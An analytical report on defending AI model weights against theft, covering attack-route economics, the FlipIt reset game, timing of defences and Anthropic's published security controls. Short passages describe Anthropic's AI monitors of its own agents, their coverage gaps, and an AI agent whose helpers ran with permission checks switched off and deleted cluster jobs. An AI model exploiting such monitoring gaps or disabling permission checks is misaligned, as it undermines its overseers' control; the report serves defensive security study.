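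### What a fivefold improvement costs

The two projects are unlikely to cost the same. A developer has thousands of laptops, network devices and supplier accounts, but perhaps ten sites that hold weights. Suppose the attacker spreads the 100 attempts evenly over five routes: infected emails, network equipment, suppliers, contractors and stolen passwords. Blocking every infected email cuts the chance of theft only from 39% to 33%. If the attacker notices and moves those attempts to the other routes, the chance returns to 39%. Mandiant saw attackers make this kind of switch, from phishing emails to phoning help desks.

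An attacker can also switch exits, for example from the network to a disk in a technician's pocket, so "five times more reliable" has to hold for every exit.

Early and late defenses may also fail together. Suppose half of the barrier's failures happen because the stolen account that let the intruder in also controls the barrier. However much the developer strengthens the barrier, its failure rate can't fall below 5%, and the chance of theft stays at 22% or more. Making entry harder would still bring the chance of theft down to 9.5%. But putting the barrier under separate accounts and administrators would probably be cheaper than either.

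False alarms are a bigger problem for early monitoring than for late monitoring, because early monitoring covers so much legitimate activity. If 5,000 laptops each produce one false alarm every 100 days, the security team has 50 to investigate every day. Requests to copy the full weights should be rare enough for someone to investigate each one.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents has the same difficulty, although it looks for misbehaving AI rather than human intruders. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes an AI supervisor that checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for over 90% of employees and raised about 10,000 alarms a week. A second model removed common false alarms, a third step summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, but Anthropic had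 not tested the filter that came after it, so the 91% doesn't measure how many real problems would have reached a person.

By August, about 50 cases a week reached researchers, according to ai.rud.is. One of the monitors covered 25% of coding agents' more consequential actions but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. A developer that tried to watch every laptop closely would also have to choose what to skip.

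A weaker defense that is ready sooner can reduce the risk of theft more than a stronger one that takes longer to build. Suppose the chance of theft is 2% a month. A project to secure laptops takes three months and halves that chance to 1%, while an enclave for the weights takes 18 months and cuts it by four-fifths, to 0.4%.

| Period | Chance of theft with neither | With the laptop project | With the enclave |
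|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 38% | 24% | 32% |
| Four years | 62% | 40% | 38% |

The enclave overtakes the laptop project only after about three and a half years, even though it is a much stronger defence once built. Some late controls are quick to introduce. A developer can require a second approval within weeks, whereas new accelerators take years to design.

Each kind of control also takes up staff time. Two extra minutes a day for 5,000 employees come to 167 hours, while an extra hour a day for 100 researchers comes to 100 hours. Which costs the company more depends on how much more it values a researcher's hour than another employee's. People may also look for ways around a control that slows them down, and they can keep using these after the original reason is gone. The AI agent whose helper deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster had started its helpers with permission checks switched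 off. It was following old instructions that nobody had revisited, ai.rud.is reports.

### Taking control back from a hidden intruder

The calculation so far treats an intrusion as a single event that succeeds or fails, but an intruder may hold a server for months, lose it when somebody rebuilds it, and break in again. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models such contests as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a server.

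Either player can seize the resource at any time by making a move, and each move has a cost. The attacker's move is a break-in, and the defender's is a reset, such as changing the password or rebuilding the server from a clean copy. Players find out who held the resource only when they move. Each player's benefit is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moves.

In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point. Van Dijk and colleagues calculated the equilibrium, the pair of intervals at which neither player gains by changing only their own. They proved that the player whose moves cost more gets zero benefit.

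For example, measure costs in days of control, and suppose a break-in costs ten days and a reset costs one. The equilibrium then looks like this:

- The defender resets the server every 20 days.
- The attacker breaks in every 200 days.
- The attacker controls the server 5% of the time, which only just covers the cost of breaking in.
- The defender controls it 95% of the time and spends 5% on resets, for a net benefit of 90%.

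The 20-day threshold follows from the cost of a break-in, which equals ten days of control. A break-in at a random moment falls, on average, halfway between two resets, so with resets every 20 days the attacker gains just enough control to cover that cost. If the defender resets every 19 days, the average break-in costs more than it gains, and the attacker does best to give up. Van Dijk and colleagues showed that a defender who resets often enough can drive out even an attacker who adapts during the game, but this is worthwhile only if resets cost much less than break-ins.

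The defender's net benefit in this version of the game is 1 − D/A, where D is the cost of a reset and A is the cost of a break-in. Doubling A through early-stage work has the same effect as halving D, which helps against intruders who are already inside. The two options tie again, so the developer should choose whichever is cheaper.

Regular resets are less effective if the attacker can find out when the last one happened. An attacker who knows that a server is rebuilt every Sunday night can break in on Monday morning and keep control for nearly a week. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend random intervals, chosen so that knowing when the last reset happened doesn't help predict the next. The attacker's best strategy against this defence is to move at regular intervals and ignore the timing of past resets. In their experiments, the defender did better still by waiting a fixed time after each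 reset before starting the random interval, which avoids resetting twice in quick succession.

Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to password resets, key rotation and virtual machine refreshes. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources, which is closer to a real network.

The game fits passwords and servers better than it fits weights. Resetting a server gives the defender back control of it, but doesn't recover weights that have already been copied. The attacker also needs control only long enough to finish one copy, not 5% of the time forever.

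Resets can still help if the copy takes a long time. In the earlier example, copying a compressed one-terabyte model took 12.5 days with checks on the answers. If the developer rebuilds each server daily and the thief breaks in at random times, each break-in lasts half a day on average, so the thief needs about 25 of them instead of one. If each break-in carries an independent 5% risk of discovery, the chance of finishing unnoticed falls from 95% to 28%. This requires both frequent rebuilding and an egress limit, without which the thief might finish before the first rebuild.

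A reset must also remove the intruder. Someone who has taken over the system that rebuilds the servers can reinstall the malware every time, and the BRICKSTORM intruders planted a copy designed to activate months later. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that designers should expect repeated total compromise, including the theft of keys. A developer protecting weights would also need at least one barrier that survives such a compromise, because a reset cannot undo the theft of a complete copy.

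### When it makes sense to wait

A developer also has to decide which weaknesses to fix before anyone exploits them. The iterated weakest link, a model from the economics of security, describes this choice. In each round, the defender chooses which of several threats to protect against, and the attacker then uses the cheapest attack that remains. Only the attacker knows for certain what each attack costs.

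In this model, a defender can be right to hold back some spending at first, even when effective defences are available. An attack shows where the defences were weakest, so the defender can fix that weakness and avoid paying to stop attacks that nobody would have tried. How long to wait depends on how much the defender already knows and how much more it costs to add a defence later.

Suppose a developer has ten possible weaknesses, each of which costs $1 million to fix in advance or $2 million after an attack. The attacker will use the three that are cheapest to exploit and then give up, but the developer can't tell which three they are. Fixing all ten in advance costs $10 million. If each attack does $500,000 of damage, waiting costs $7.5 million, or $2.5 million for each of the three attacks, and is the better choice. If each attack does $5 million of damage, waiting costs $21 million, and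 fixing all ten in advance is better.

British banks have seen attackers shift targets in this way. When the banks introduced chip-based cards in shops, fraudsters used cloned British cards at foreign cash machines that lacked chip protection. Fraud in online shopping and other payments made without presenting a card rose much more than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began to give customers card readers for online payments.

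The model suggests that an AI developer should time its defences differently in different parts of its network. An intruder who gets no further than one laptop does limited damage and reveals a weakness, so the developer can wait to see attacks before adding some of its early defences. But it should build the barrier around the weights before anyone tests it, because it may lose all the weights in the first successful attack. Some of the money will go on defending against attacks that never come.

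This argument for acting early at the last step is about timing, so a developer could follow it and still spend most of its money on protecting laptops. It also fails if the developer wouldn't notice the intruder on the laptop, because a developer can't learn from an attack it doesn't detect. Reactive defence therefore works only with good detection.

Blocking one way of copying a model can also make its weights a more attractive target. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it makes distillation harder and checks its customers more strictly. By this reasoning, a developer that gets better at preventing copying needs to protect its weights better, even if the weights haven't changed.

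### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic's August report lists ten security controls for weights. They match those in Anthropic's February report, which describes each one briefly. The table sorts them by the part of an intrusion they mainly affect.

| Control | Stage | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security keys for logging in | Early | A fake login page can't collect a usable login |
| Only approved software runs on employees' devices | Early | Blocks unknown malware |
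| Only approved devices can log in to systems containing weights | Early | A stolen password fails on an unknown computer |
| Network segmentation | Middle | Slows the spread from less sensitive systems to more sensitive ones |
| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | Middle | A stolen login soon expires |
| Limits on where privileged requests may come from | Middle | A stolen token fails on the intruder's own servers |
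| Central monitoring with automatic detection of anomalies | Middle | May reveal an intruder at any stage |
| Approval by a second employee | Last | One stolen account is not enough to reach the weights |
| Restrictions on cloud storage | Last | Nobody can write the weights to storage outside the company's control |
| Egress limits | Last | Makes copying terabytes slower and easier to notice |

Three controls are early, four are in the middle and three are at the last step, though some could be classified differently. For example, the rule about approved devices could count as early because it checks a laptop, or as last-step because the check happens at the entrance to systems that hold weights. It is counted as early here. Moving it to the last step would give two early, four middle and four last-step controls.

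The middle of the intrusion has the most entries on the list, though it gets little attention in a debate about early and late defences. Middle controls slow the intruder's search and make it easier to notice. Hourly re-authentication is close to the resets in *FlipIt*. Someone who steals a login at a random moment can use it for half an hour on average, then has to steal it again to continue.

In the hypothetical theft, officers working through the engineer's laptop pass the device check and would probably also get past Anthropic's limit on where requests come from, but they still face the last-step controls. Approved-software rules should block the program they install to keep their access after a restart, but exploit code can run inside the memory of the document reader, which is approved.

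A count of controls doesn't show how Anthropic divides its budget or how well each control works. In August, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, and the report doesn't identify which six, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has a good reason for the secrecy, since the caveats would show an attacker where to look. But without them, outsiders can't tell whether the strongest protection is at the laptop or at the weights.

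#### Attackers outside the scope

Anthropic designed these protections mainly for criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and industrial spies. The February report puts three groups out of scope:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through novel attack chains (new combinations of flaws and techniques) or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build novel attack chains with zero-days
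- sophisticated insiders

Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The group is larger than its name suggests, because it includes any engineer who could ask to work on such a system, even one without special skills.

Anthropic says that defending against these attackers requires more investment than it has made so far. The ten controls are therefore evidence of how one developer protects weights from capable criminals. They would also make a state's work harder, but the mix is not Anthropic's answer to how to stop a state.

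The list does fit the argument for several layers. Criminals usually make many low-effort attempts and move on when a target proves difficult, so early controls bring quick benefits. A state that wants a particular model can't switch to another target. If Anthropic extended its protections to cover attacks by states, the calculation with 100 attempts suggests that most of the additional effort should go to barriers that withstand repeated attempts, unless the company could learn quickly from the failures.

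### What other developers publish

OpenAI and Google publish less information for a direct comparison. OpenAI's most concrete recent commitments, offline training and quickly halting research jobs, concern the late stages. It made them to contain its own models, so they don't show how much effort it puts into keeping people out. In 2024 the company also described two last-step controls in its research network, which required several people to approve access to stored weights and let traffic out only to approved destinations.

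Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's security levels when recommending how well to protect models with dangerous capabilities. Each level sets the overall strength of protection but not how to divide effort between early and late stages. RAND's higher levels add measures closer to the weights, so a developer that moves up the scale will usually shift its new spending towards the late stages.

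These publications serve different purposes, and companies have reasons to advertise some defences and hide others. An egress limit is fairly safe to announce, because knowing about it doesn't help an intruder raise it. Describing how the security team spots unusual logins would help an attacker more. Published lists may therefore make developers look more committed to last-step controls than they are. For instance, the four security measures that Anthropic highlighted in its May 2025 summary were egress limits, two-party authorisation, control of the software on employees' devices, and rules for managing changes.

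#### One choice made in public

Anthropic has described at least one decision about how to assign limited staff. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap includes two long-term "moonshot" security projects, one on proving what a server has computed and the other on a mock-up of a secure research environment. It also includes many smaller improvements across the company, meant to protect the weights and the training process. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of the moonshots from 15 May to 30 September so that the people involved could work on the smaller improvements.

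The company used the weakest-link argument to support the list, writing that security requires getting "a large number of small things right". It also doubted that isolated networks, the basis of the SL5 draft, would be feasible within one to two years, but it still planned to finish the first phase and form a firmer view.

This decision favoured many modest improvements over a few ambitious ones, which doesn't correspond neatly to a choice between early and late defences. The public roadmap doesn't list the improvements, which could range from patching laptops to tightening approvals. But the decision does show why lead time matters. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, which would make their weights far more valuable to a state. An isolated network that is ready in 2028 would not protect those weights before then.

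The smaller improvements may not be ready in time either. Anthropic's target for completing "a strong majority" of them is 1 July 2027, some months after the date it considers plausible for such models. It expects to have met most of the roadmap's goals by the time the models arrive, and it can install improvements as they become ready. With so little time, the order in which it installs them could matter as much as the division between early and late stages. A developer should not hold back a second approval for copying weights, which takes weeks to introduce, until it finishes a two-year programme for laptops, or leave an exposed firewall unpatched until it has built an enclave.
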